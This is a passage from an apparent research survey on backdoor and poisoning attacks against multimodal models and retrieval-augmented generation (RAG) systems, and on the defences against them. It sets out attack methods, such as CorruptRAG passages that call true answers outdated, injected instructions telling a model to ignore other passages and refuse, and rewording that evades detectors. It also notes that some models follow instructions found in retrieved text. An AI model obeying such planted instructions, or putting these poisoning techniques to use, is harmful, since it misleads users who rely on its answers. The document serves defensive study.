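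Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, found a similar imbalance in a diffusion model, a type of model that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. They used InstructPix2Pix, which edits a picture according to a written instruction, and trained it on photographs of faces. The attacker wanted it to produce a picture of a cat. To measure each trigger's contribution, Wang and colleagues calculated how much closer the output was to the attacker's picture than to the correct one. Call this *v*(*T*) with only the text trigger, *v*(*I*) with only the image trigger, *v*(*I*,*T*) with both and *v*(∅) with neither. The contribution of the text trigger is

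½[*v*(*T*) − *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*(*I*,*T*) − *v*(*I*)],

which averages the effect of adding it to a clean input and to one that already has the image trigger. The formula for the image trigger is the same with *I* and *T* exchanged.

Across three pairs of triggers and poison rates from 1% to 10%, the text trigger contributed between 0.74 and 1.00 and the image trigger between 0.004 and 0.14. Using both together was never better than the sum of their separate effects. When Wang and colleagues trained the model with only an image trigger, the attack succeeded 61% to 78% of the time, compared with 99.6% for each text trigger alone. They suggest that the model learns the text trigger first because text gives a stronger and more consistent training signal, and then gains little from learning the image trigger. They tested one model on one dataset.

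These results mean that an image defence could fail on such a model. If the attacker plants both triggers, a defender who removes the image trigger may leave the backdoor almost unchanged.

### Checking the caption against the picture

Image–text data also gives defenders something that plain text lacks. Each caption comes with a picture, so they can check whether the two agree.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, developed CASCADE for attacks that put a trigger in a picture and replace its caption. Suppose the attacker adds a trigger to a photograph of a deer and captions it as a banana. CASCADE uses an image-captioning model to predict, from the picture alone, what the embedding of an honest caption would be. It then compares two similarities:

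Δ = |Sim(picture, predicted caption) − Sim(picture, actual caption)|.

If the deer picture has a similarity of 0.8 to the predicted caption and 0.2 to the banana caption, Δ is 0.6. An unpoisoned caption with a similarity of 0.7 would give a Δ of only 0.1.

This first stage labels some pairs as probably honest and the 100 pairs with the largest Δ as probably poisoned. The second stage compares the captions of the uncertain pairs with the captions of those 100. An attacker who targets one class has to write many captions about it, so the planted captions tend to be similar. CASCADE uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to set a limit on the share of poison it misses. The limit is valid only if the remaining planted captions are like those 100, which CASCADE chose because their pairs had the largest Δ.

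Chen, Li and colleagues tested nine attacks on CC3M, a collection of web pictures with captions, at a poison rate of 0.5%, and the average AUROC was 0.9867. When they set the threshold low enough to catch every poisoned pair, the average false-positive rate (FPR) was 5.79%, compared with 45.84% for a simpler test of how well picture and caption match. Training on the filtered data cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 80.37% to 0.12%. Accuracy on clean pictures was 58.17%, close to the 59.69% of a model trained without poison.

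CASCADE did worse when the poisoned pairs were more plausible. When it detected every poisoned pair, its false positive rate (FPR) was 11.5% for an attack with consistent labels and 15.4% for BadCLIP, which optimises the trigger to bring the picture closer to the target caption. Chen, Li and colleagues also designed attacks specifically against CASCADE by optimising the trigger and writing more varied captions, which raised the average FPR to at most 11.38%. All these attacks put the trigger in the picture, so the results don't show how well CASCADE would detect a trigger in the caption.

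*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of attacks, including some on text. It calculates six scores for each picture and its caption, using public encoders and without training the model that the attacker wants to poison. Four compare neighbours, so a pair is suspicious if the picture resembles pictures of dogs but the caption resembles captions about cars. Another measures how often a phrase occurs in the collection. The last measures whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit the captions of similar pictures better. This is close to the deletion tests in ONION and BKI, but the pictures determine which captions are used for comparison.

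TraceGuard then identifies examples that rank highly on several combinations of these scores, and uses the data to set how many to remove. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. Against the Text-Guided Backdoor attack, it removed all the poison, while a test of how well each picture matched its caption found only 9.1% of it. The frequency of repeated phrases separated this poison from clean examples especially well. Exact repetition makes text easier to search than images, because a defender can count a phrase across millions of documents, whereas a visual trigger may look slightly different in each picture.

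A high detection rate did not always stop the attack, because the few poisoned captions that remained were enough to keep the backdoor working. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the *ToxicTextCLIP* poison, but the attack's success rate after training was 94.0%, compared with 93.1% before. In a separate test, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left the success rate at 79.0%, while removing all of it reduced the rate to 1.55%.

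An attacker could also avoid repetition by varying the wording. When the Text-Guided Backdoor attack used just two alternative phrasings, the share of poison that TraceGuard removed fell to 12.7%, and the ASR after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. TraceGuard also missed the poison from BadCLIP++, a more elaborate attack on CLIP, at all four poison rates below 5% that Li and colleagues tested. Even when a collection contained no poison, TraceGuard removed between 5% and 10% of the examples, or 20% if they came from mixed sources.

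CASCADE and TraceGuard rely on comparing a picture with text that describes the same thing, which isn't possible for a plain document with no picture. Only the phrase counts would work unchanged, and an attacker can defeat those by varying the wording.

### Which failures come from text itself

Image attacks can also work with very little poison, so the low poison rate in the 250-document study is not peculiar to language. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2022) planted a working image backdoor in a CLIP-style model with about 300 poisoned pictures in a collection of 3 million, a rate of 0.01%. Narcissus, the clean-label image attack, can work on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned pictures, a rate of 0.05%. These low rates come mainly from large training sets and efficient attacks, and a defence that works only when several per cent of the data is poisoned would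 miss these image attacks too.

The lack of classes comes from the task, not from the use of text. Activation clustering and CUBE can work on labelled text, and the image methods struggle with pictures that have no single label, such as the street scenes used to train object detectors. An email spam filter may therefore suit these methods better than an image-captioning model.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, offer the best evidence that a defence can work across different kinds of data. They argue that methods for finding poison in training sets are generally restricted to classification tasks rather than to images. Their detector, Telltale, uses neither representations nor classes. It records the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its prediction is) for each training example on every pass through the dataset. Any model that learns by reducing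 a loss produces these values, whether its input is a picture, a recording or a sentence.

A simple rule about high or low loss wouldn't be enough. With an ordinary patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, the poisoned pictures had a lower loss than the clean ones. With Narcissus they had a higher loss, and with a backdoor that worked only on pictures from one class, the two overlapped. Telltale therefore examines how the loss fluctuates:

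1. Train the model normally, and keep only the part of each example's loss record from after training has settled down.
2. Compress the record with a small neural network to reduce noise.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the record as a combination of slow and fast oscillations.
4. Group similar records with an algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of groups, and remove the examples it identifies as poison.

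Telltale needs no clean reference data. On CIFAR-10, it found between 97.2% and 99.9% of the poisoned images for four types of trigger and wrongly flagged at most 0.23% of the clean ones. Gao and colleagues report that across all their tests, including those on audio and text, it found at least 95.52% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of the clean ones. If it found 95.52% of the 250 poisoned documents in a training set, about 11 would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to install a reliable backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

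That performance may not carry over to pretraining, because Telltale needs a long record of the loss on each example. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues trained for 120 passes through the data and used the losses from roughly the last 25 to 35. Developers of large language models usually go through most of their training text only once or a few times. They could measure the loss on every document at many points during training, but this would take a lot of computation, and the model would still not have learned repeatedly from the same examples. Fine-tuning on a small dataset is a more realistic use, although it also often involves only a few passes. The limitation comes from the training method, so it would apply equally to a model that saw each picture once.

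Triggers are hard to reconstruct because of text itself. Words are discrete, so a defender can't improve a guess through small changes, whatever the task or the size of the training set. Discreteness also helps a defender who already knows a trigger phrase, since an ordinary text search will find every document that contains it. The difficulty of natural-looking triggers comes only partly from text, since images can contain them too. But an attacker can reword a sentence or change its structure without making it look damaged, which removes the exact repetition that a text search relies on.

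## The case that document collections are easier to protect

The passages in a RAG system stay separate from the language model, whereas training blends all the examples into one set of weights. Operators can therefore delete a bad passage, test how a passage affects an answer, settle an answer by majority vote across passages, and record where each passage came from. Some of this is possible with training data too, but it usually takes much more work.

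### Deleting the poison

A defender who finds a planted passage can delete it, while a poisoned model must be retrained or repaired. Retraining Souly and colleagues' largest model would mean processing about 260 billion tokens again.

Deletion is also easy to undo. If an employee deletes a suspicious memo from a company's collection and the memo turns out to be genuine, the employee can put it back, so a false alarm does little lasting damage.

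Deleting a poisoned passage only works if every copy is removed. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, cites a 2024 demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot revealed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document. That was a leak, not a poisoning, but a planted passage could survive in the same way. The survey also describes an attack called BRRA, which keeps adding documents based on the model's own biased answers. Deleting the original passages would leave those documents in place.

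The argument also holds only if the attacker has changed nothing but the collection. In an attack called TrojanRAG, the attacker trains a backdoor into the retriever, so that a trigger in the question makes it fetch the attacker's text. Cleaning the collection would not remove that backdoor, so the defender would still have to repair a trained model.

### Testing one passage at a time

To measure exactly how much one training picture matters, a defender would have to retrain the network without it. Even Khaddaj and colleagues' statistical estimates required 100,000 trained networks per experiment. In a RAG system, the defender can remove one passage, ask the question again and compare the two answers.

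Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, built a defence on this test and called it the Zero-Knowledge Inference Patch, or ZKIP. It needs no examples of poison and no list of correct answers. For each question, it works as follows:

1. Answer the question from all *k* retrieved passages.
2. Leave out each passage in turn and answer again, which takes *k* more runs.
3. Turn the answers into embeddings and measure *sᵢ*, the similarity between the full answer and the answer without passage *i*.
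4. Estimate Δ*Hᵢ*, the amount by which the model's uncertainty falls when passage *i* is missing. (The estimate uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote.)
5. Remove the passage with the highest score, where

*Aᵢ* = (1 − *sᵢ*) + 0.5 · max(0, Δ*Hᵢ*).

Suppose one planted passage makes the model answer that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. Without it, the model names Sam Altman and is more certain. If *s* is 0.4 and Δ*H* is 0.6, the passage scores 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Removing a legitimate passage that repeats information found in others might give an *s* of 0.98 and no change in uncertainty, for a score of 0.02.

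With five passages, the test takes six runs of the language model per question. The final answer doesn't require a seventh run, because the model has already answered without the removed passage.

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues tested ZKIP on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. They counted an attack as successful if a poisoned passage outranked the correct one and misled the model. At a poison rate of 10%, the attack success rate was 10.1% with an ordinary retriever and no defence, and zero with ZKIP. But ZKIP sometimes removed useful passages. With a retriever they had trained to rank poison lower, the correct passage was among the top five for 31.8% of questions at a poison rate of 30%, and ZKIP reduced this to 27.4%.

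The absence of successful attacks against ZKIP is weaker evidence than it looks, because each test had only 33 to 190 questions that the attack could have affected, and even without a defence it succeeded on at most about a tenth of them. Zero successes in 190 attempts is still statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.6%. The poison consisted of correct passages that a language model had rewritten to be false, and Kumar, Nielson and colleagues had not yet tested ZKIP against PoisonedRAG.

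They also point out the method's main weakness. Their tests put at most one planted passage among the five. If two planted passages both name Tim Cook, removing either one leaves the other to support the false answer, so both score close to zero. With four planted passages and one genuine one, ZKIP might even remove the genuine one, because the model could become more certain without it. The published code includes a version that removes several passages one after another, but Kumar, Nielson and colleagues report no results for it.

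Traceback methods try to find the passages behind a suspect answer. RAGForensics (2025) asks a language model which of the retrieved passages support the answer. RAGOrigin (2025) scores candidate passages by their retrieval rank, their relevance to the question and their influence on the answer, then uses clustering to separate those that are probably responsible. These methods make it practical to delete poisoned passages, since a user who complains about an answer rarely knows which passage caused it. However, they don't help until someone notices that the answer is wrong.

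Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, developed a method called TRACE that runs before the model answers. It measures how strongly each token in a retrieved passage pushes the model towards the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". If *xᵢ* is the embedding of token *i* and *y* is that phrase, then

influence(*xᵢ*) = ‖∇ log *P*(*y* | *x*)‖,

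where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to *xᵢ*. A large value means that a small change to the token would greatly change the probability of the phrase. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and keeps those that recur in several passages. In the PoisonedRAG example, these should include "Tim Cook". It then repeats the measurement with each recurring phrase in place of "Yes, the answer is:", and raises an alarm if the same influential tokens turn up in several passages again.

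At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected more than 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks on nearly all of the six models. At an intermediate setting, tested on three models, it detected 88.1% and raised a false alarm on 13.2% of unattacked questions. It also identified the attacker's target answer in about 90% of attacks on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. It took about one second per question on two of the models, compared with five to nine seconds for RAGForensics. The defender needs access to the model's weights to calculate the gradients, so TRACE can't be used with most commercial models.

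Unpoisoned passages can also agree with one another. Chen, Chen and colleagues collected 17 unattacked questions for which at least three retrieved passages supported the correct answer. TRACE's false-positive rate on these was 39.2%. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because TRACE looks for several passages that support the same answer, and a good collection contains such passages when a fact is well documented.

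### Outvoting the attacker

Voting defences treat agreement between passages as a reason to trust an answer. They are attractive largely because they can come with a proof of robustness. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* and describe it as the first certified defence for RAG systems.

A multiple-choice question is the simplest example. The retriever fetches ten passages, and the language model answers the question once for each passage, using only that passage. Suppose eight of the answers are A, one is B and one is "I don't know". If an attacker replaces three of the passages that led to A with passages that support B, A still wins by 5 to 4, but replacing four makes B win by 5 to 4.

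This result holds however the planted passages are worded, because each one can change only the answer based on it. In an ordinary RAG system, the model reads all ten passages together, so a single passage with an instruction to ignore the others may decide the answer.

An attacker who can only add passages is weaker than one who can replace them, because the added passages push out whichever ones ranked lowest. If four planted passages push out the vote for B, the abstention and two votes for A, the six remaining honest passages all support A, which wins by 6 to 4. In general, the result is safe if A's lead among the remaining honest passages is greater than the number of planted ones.

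Most questions don't come with a fixed list of answers, and a simple count would treat "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" as different. RobustRAG therefore counts keywords:

1. Divide the retrieved passages into separate groups, normally with one passage in each.
2. Have the language model answer the question from each group alone, or reply "I don't know".
3. Extract the keywords from each answer, and count how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within an answer doesn't raise its count.
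4. Discard the keywords that appear in too few answers.
5. Give the language model the question and the remaining keywords, without any passages, and have it write the final answer.

For short answers, the threshold in step 4 is 3 or a fifth of the number of answers other than "I don't know", whichever is lower. With ten such answers, a keyword must appear in at least two. A false keyword that comes from only one planted passage is therefore removed, but one that comes from two planted passages can reach the last step, where it competes with the true keywords.

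To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues work out which keywords survive whatever the attacker does, which can never survive, and which the attacker can add or leave out. They then have the model answer using every combination of keywords the attacker could produce. If every answer is correct, no planted passage can cause a wrong one. The check requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be honest, so an operator can use it to measure how well the defence works on test questions, but not to certify the answer to a user's new question.

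A second version of RobustRAG has the model predict the next token from each passage separately, then adds up the probabilities. One passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so the attacker can't change which token is chosen if the leading one is far enough ahead.

The table shows results for Llama 2 with ten passages from Google Search. The last column gives the accuracy that RobustRAG is certain to keep if an attacker plants one passage among the ten. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about recent news. The first row uses simple voting and the others use keywords.

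| Task | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

Voting works very well on multiple-choice questions. For short answers, the guarantee covers only about a third of the questions, although accuracy without an attack hardly changes. The defence harms biographies most, because reducing passages to a list of keywords loses much of their content. The tests are small, with 100 questions in each set and 50 biographies.

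The defence does better against actual attacks than the guarantee suggests. With one PoisonedRAG passage among the ten, Mistral 7B answered 41% of the Natural Questions correctly without a defence and gave the attacker's answer to 37%. With the keyword version of RobustRAG, it answered 64% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 12%. The extra runs made the system between 1.2 and 3.7 times slower, rather than ten times, because each run reads only one of the ten passages.

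The guarantee falls to zero when the attacker controls five of the ten passages, and an attacker who plants several passages per question may well control that many. Voting can't protect a fact that appears in only one document, because a single planted passage can match it. RobustRAG also doesn't yet handle questions that require the model to combine several passages.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) provides a similar guarantee for training sets. The method divides the training examples into many separate parts, trains a classifier on each part and lets the classifiers vote, so an extra training example can change only one vote. For at least half of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, it guaranteed that the result would stay the same if an attacker inserted up to nine pictures into the training set of 50,000. RobustRAG's guarantee counts only the planted passages that reach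 the top ten, so it holds however many others the attacker adds to the collection. It also doesn't require training many classifiers, each on a small part of the data.

### Using rank and contradictions

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) try to keep the vote without reducing the passages to keywords. Three of them had also worked on RobustRAG, and the new defence begins the same way, by getting one answer from each passage. It discards passages that lead to "I don't know". A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The defence searches for the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, and the language model writes the final answer from the full text of those passages.

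If three passages say that Mount Everest is the highest mountain and two say that it is Mount Fuji, the defence keeps the three. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked passages. With ten passages there are only 1,024 possible sets, so a computer can check them all in milliseconds.

Shen and colleagues planted an instruction to the language model in either the first-ranked or the last-ranked of the ten passages. The table gives accuracy for Natural Questions and a score out of 100 for biographies, all with GPT-4o-mini.

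| Defence | Questions: no attack | Attack on first passage | Attack on last passage | Biographies: no attack | Attack on first passage | Attack on last passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG barely reduced performance when there was no attack, and it kept the biographies close to their original quality. The attack tested here needs only one passage, so the experiment is a fair test of whether a defence can isolate one malicious passage, but not of how well it handles several that support one another.

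The proof behind ReliabilityRAG is also less solid than RobustRAG's. Shen and colleagues show that the chosen set is very likely to contain no planted passages if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages, there are enough passages in total, and the contradiction model rarely makes mistakes. The last condition is demanding. With two planted passages and eight honest ones, the model must wrongly flag a contradiction in fewer than about 6% of pairs of honest passages, and the limit becomes stricter as the number of honest passages grows. The model they used is 91% accurate on an ordinary benchmark and 70% on one with deliberately difficult examples. These figures also count other kinds of mistake, so they are only a rough guide to whether the condition holds.

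Checking every set would take too long when there are many passages, so Shen and colleagues draw 20 random samples of two passages each, answer the question from each sample, and look for contradictions among the answers. Higher-ranked passages are more likely to be sampled. In the experiments with 50 passages, each passage had nine-tenths the sampling weight of the one ranked just above it.

These weights make poison at the bottom of the ranking almost harmless. The last of the 50 passages would appear in a sample for only about 2% of questions. An attack on the last passage left GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Natural Questions unchanged at 68.6%, while an attack on the first lowered it to 60.8%.

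Shen and colleagues also report that accuracy held up fairly well when the attacker controlled 40% of the passages. But they gave the attacker the lowest-ranked ones, and the bottom 20 passages have less than 4% of the total weight. If the attacker instead planted five passages at the top, the weighting would help the attacker, because those five would have 41% of the total weight and about 13 of the 20 samples would contain at least one of them.

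How much rank can be trusted depends on the retriever. Search engine companies have spent more than two decades making it hard for spammers to reach the top results. A retriever that only compares embeddings has no such protection, and an attacker can often get a passage to the top by copying the question into it.

### Making planted passages harder to retrieve

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, aim to keep such passages out of the top results. They object that RobustRAG needs several retrieved documents that can each answer the question alone, and that running a large language model on every document takes too much computation for many real systems. Their two defences work inside the retriever, which is usually a much smaller model.

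RAGPart relies on the fact that a fragment of an honest document usually has a similar embedding to the whole document. Text that an attacker has added to attract the retriever may sit in only one or two fragments. The defence works in four steps:

1. Cut every document into fragments, for example five, and compute an embedding for each fragment.
2. For every possible choice of three fragments, average their embeddings. Five fragments give ten such averages.
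3. Search the collection ten times, using a different one of the ten averages for each document each time.
4. Return the documents that appear most often in the ten lists of results.

Suppose two of a document's five fragments contain the attacker's text. Of the ten averages, one contains neither fragment, six contain one and three contain both. Assume that one poisoned fragment is too weak to get the document retrieved once its embedding is averaged with those of two clean fragments, which depends on the retriever and the attack. If the document needs both fragments to reach the top results, it does so in only three searches out of ten, and clean documents receive more votes. If the attacker spreads the text over three fragments, seven of the ten averages contain at least two of them, and the defence can fail.

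RAGMask is designed to find the words that got a document retrieved. The retriever first fetches more documents than it needs. RAGMask then hides one short stretch of each document at a time and measures the document's similarity to the question again. If hiding a stretch makes the similarity fall sharply, RAGMask deletes that stretch. It then ranks the shortened documents again. A passage that ranked highly because of a few planted words should drop, while a clean document should stay relevant because its relevant content is spread throughout.

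Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences on Natural Questions and a set of financial questions, using four retrievers and four attacks. Each attack added text to documents unrelated to a question so that the retriever would fetch them. Both defences reduced the share of questions for which the retriever fetched these documents, under all four attacks. RAGPart reduced it slightly more, while RAGMask preserved the retrieval of useful documents slightly better but needed more computation for each question.

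A simple perplexity filter caught some of the attacks that added strings of odd tokens, but not those that used fluent text. On Natural Questions, poisoned documents that contained a copy of the question were slightly more fluent than clean ones, with an average perplexity of 119 compared with 143.

These experiments measure whether the retriever fetched a poisoned document, not whether the language model then gave the wrong answer. They also leave out the kind of poison that is hardest to detect. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document that says "The capital of France is Berlin". It is about the capital of France, so a good retriever should fetch it, and nothing in its embedding shows that it is false. Zou and colleagues' fluent false passages often succeeded in this way, without any text added to attract the retriever.

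### Knowing where a passage came from

If the text of a passage doesn't show that it is false, information about its origin may help. A document collection can store a source, an owner and a date with every passage, and its operator can restrict who may add to it. An attacker then needs a stolen account or access to a source used to update the collection. A RAG system can also list the sources of the passages supplied to the model for a particular answer. Developers can record the sources of training data too, but a trained model's weights don't show which of them led to an answer.

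There is little direct evidence of how well this works as a defence. ReliabilityRAG comes closest, because it can use any reliability score, such as a document's citation count or PageRank, which rates web pages by the links that point to them. In the experiments with weights, however, Shen and colleagues calculated the weights from each passage's rank alone, so the results don't show what real information about sources would add.

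Information about sources also has to be hard to forge. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on rank or dates because attackers can manipulate both. Tran, Dang and colleagues describe AuthChain, an attack that writes signs of authority into the planted text. A defender should therefore identify a document's source from the system that received it, never from the document's own text.

Digital signatures can strengthen the record. If publishers signed their documents, checking the signatures would expose a forged or altered company memo, but it wouldn't show that the contents are true. An attacker who takes over the publisher's account or steals its key can still produce documents with valid signatures.

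A source can also be wrong without any attack. Xiang and colleagues mention that Google's AI Overviews once suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable content on the web pages it had used. A correct record of where that advice came from would have helped someone remove it afterwards, but would have prevented it only if the operator had already rated the source poorly.

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG count passages, so five pages from the same website get five votes. Allowing each source only one vote could make voting more robust, because an attacker would need several apparently independent sources to win. Getting those sources into a company's collection would be hard if an administrator approves each one, but it would be much easier on the open web, where an attacker can register five websites.

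Restricting who can write to the collection has a similar limit. It suits a staff handbook that only a few people edit, but a collection that takes in customer emails, support tickets or shared files accepts text from many more people than its authorised editors. A web search tool is useful because it reads pages written by strangers.

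## The case that document collections are harder to protect

Voting and contradiction checks need several unpoisoned passages about each question, and records of where text came from help most when the operator controls who may add it. Many collections lack enough such passages, that control, or both. An attacker may also need only one ordinary-looking passage, which can take effect without any training run.

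### One passage per question

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduces CorruptRAG, an attack that plants one passage for each target question, whereas PoisonedRAG normally plants five. The attacker uses that passage to dismiss the correct answer as out of date and present a false one as the latest information. The attacker must know the question and its correct answer, but needs no access to the collection, the language model or the retriever's parameters.

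The CorruptRAG evaluation used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article. The retriever fetched five passages per question. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of PoisonedRAG, then that of CorruptRAG, with both attacks limited to one planted passage per question.

| Language model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
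|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 54% / 90% | 60% / 92% | 55% / 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% / 97% | 83% / 98% | 69% / 92% |
| GPT-4o | 52% / 89% | 67% / 84% | 61% / 85% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 58% / 94% | 77% / 97% | 57% / 94% |

A second version, in which a language model rewrites the planted text as more natural prose, succeeded in 85% to 97% of cases. All four models are old by late-2026 standards, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

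The number of passages an attacker needs doesn't grow with the collection, because a planted passage competes only with honest passages on the same subject. Let *sₖ(Q)* be the score of the *k*-th best honest passage for question *Q*. A single planted passage *T′* reaches the top-k if

Sim(*f(Q)*, *g(T′)*) > *sₖ(Q)*.

If the operator adds a million pages about other subjects, *sₖ(Q)* stays the same. Retrieving more passages didn't help much either, as CorruptRAG's success rate was about the same with 30 passages as with five.

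However, this budget covers only one question, or a few related ones. Corrupting the answers to a thousand unrelated questions takes roughly a thousand passages, whereas 250 poisoned training documents can install a backdoor that works on any input containing the trigger.

The attacker also has to guess what people will ask, but not the exact wording. When a language model reworded the questions before retrieval, CorruptRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 91%. Tran, Dang and colleagues describe an attack called UniC-RAG that uses a small set of passages to target many questions at once. It requires access to the retriever's parameters, and it works well only if the attacker's sample of questions resembles what users really ask.

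### Falsehoods without a trigger

Defenders can look for a backdoor's trigger, because it must be distinctive enough for a model to learn. A poisoned passage in a document collection can be harder to find, because it can do damage with a false statement in ordinary prose.

The CorruptRAG paper tested a language model as a screen for poisoned text on Natural Questions. When the planted passages contained an explicit instruction to the model, the screen caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of clean inputs. Against CorruptRAG, it caught only 10% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged 20% of clean inputs, which is worse than flagging a fifth of all inputs at random.

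The attacker starts each of these passages with a copy of the target question to get it retrieved, which leaves some mark to detect. A filter could search for such copies, but Zou and colleagues' fluent false passages often succeeded without them. Comparing a passage's claim with other documents is more promising, and there is no equivalent check for a patch of pixels. The comparison works only if the other documents are correct and up to date.

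### When an honest correction looks like poison

Operators use retrieval partly because a language model's knowledge is out of date, so some of the most useful passages contradict what the model learned in training. Suppose Maria Lind ran a company until last month, when Omar Reyes replaced her. A model that finished training last year would answer "Lind" without retrieval, and four older passages in the collection also name her. The company then adds a press release announcing that Reyes is now chief executive and that earlier pages are out of date.

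Now suppose instead that Lind still runs the company and an attacker has planted the same press release, word for word. The model's memory and the four older passages are also the same as before, so any check that uses only these will treat the two releases alike:

- A comparison with the model's memory flags the release, because the model remembers Lind.
- A vote among the five passages goes to Lind by four to one.
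- A test that leaves out one passage at a time finds that the answer changes from Reyes to Lind without the release, and removes it.

Each check stops the attack, but it also makes the system give last month's answer when the release is genuine. Khaddaj and colleagues described the same problem in image datasets, using the example of cats in hats.

CorruptRAG takes advantage of this by imitating a correction. Its designers tested a defence that adds more passages supporting the correct answer. On Natural Questions, this cut the success rate of the one-passage PoisonedRAG attack from 69% to 14%, but cut CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%. The extra passages mostly overcame a plain falsehood, but were much less effective against a passage that gave a reason to disregard them. Filtering out words such as "outdated" and "latest" is unlikely to help, since the attack still worked when they deleted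 these words one at a time.

A defender can tell the two press releases apart by looking beyond their text. The genuine one should come from the company's own account. Other documents will also soon mention a real appointment, while the company will probably deny a false one. An operator could therefore hold back any passage that contradicts older ones until a second source or an employee confirms it. If a company's collection receives 200 genuine corrections and one planted passage a month, somebody has to check all 201. A company could manage that, but a web search service would find it much harder, and users would get the old answers until the new passages were confirmed.

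### No training run in between

A developer can search training data for poison before releasing a model, but a planted passage can affect answers as soon as a retrieval system indexes it. The attacker can then ask the target question, see whether the attack worked and revise the text.

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov used this kind of feedback in a *jamming* attack, which is meant to make the system refuse to answer. In *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), they suggest that a business owner might use jamming to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary, or an employee might use it to hide customer complaints. Refusals are also less likely to arouse suspicion than false answers, because they give the user nothing to fact-check and language models often decline to answer for ordinary reasons.

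The attacker plants one passage, which Shafran and colleagues call a blocker document, and keeps editing it to bring the system's response closer to a refusal. They tested the attack on six small open models, using two retrievers and 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS MARCO. They counted a question as jammed if the system answered it before the attack but not afterwards. The attack jammed between 28% and 73% of the questions, depending on the set-up. The retriever never fetched a blocker for the other questions, so an operator who tested the system on those would not have noticed the attack.

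Models that scored higher on a standard safety benchmark tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because they refuse more readily. A simpler attack uses a passage containing an instruction to ignore everything else and refuse. This stopped models from answering up to 90% of questions. It works only on models that follow instructions found in retrieved text, and developers are trying to train models not to do so.

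The edited blockers would be hard to produce unnoticed on a live system. An average run took 160 rounds, with 32 new versions of the passage in each, or about 5,100 in total. For each version, an attacker on a live system would have to edit the passage, wait for the system to index it and ask the question again. The attacker could instead practise on a private copy, but blockers written for one of the six models jammed at most 19% of questions on another. In direct attacks, Shafran and colleagues jammed three of ten questions on GPT-4o-mini, one of ten on GPT-4o and three of ten on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Those tests are too small to show how vulnerable large models are.

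The defences that question the model about each passage separately should cope well with jamming. RobustRAG, for example, discards "I don't know" answers, so if it recognised the refusal caused by a single blocker document, it would drop that answer and still use the others.

### Collections open to strangers

Even an internal collection can contain text from strangers, for example through support tickets. The risk is more serious for specialist collections, where a wrong answer could affect a patient's treatment or a legal case. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, tested how easily an attacker could get planted text retrieved from medical collections. They used three collections, three retrievers, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted content, which gives 225 combinations.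 The largest collection held about two million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The planted content included invented personal details and diagnoses, as well as passages unrelated to medicine.

In each test, the attacker joined the planted content to a copy of the question. Xian and colleagues counted the attack as a success if the retriever ranked the combined text among the top two passages. They report similarly high success rates across collections, retrievers and types of content. In one typical combination, the rate was 78%. When GPT-4 reworded the questions before retrieval, the rate was still about 80% in most cases. Tests on a set of Australian legal questions gave similar results.

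They explain the result by the geometry of the embeddings. Let *q* be the question and *p* the planted content, and suppose that their embeddings are nearly perpendicular. Xian and colleagues found that joining the two texts then shifts the embedding in a direction *w* roughly perpendicular to the question's own:

*f*(*q* + *p*) ≈ *f*(*q*) + *w*, with *f*(*q*) · *w* ≈ 0.

The similarity between the question and the planted passage is therefore

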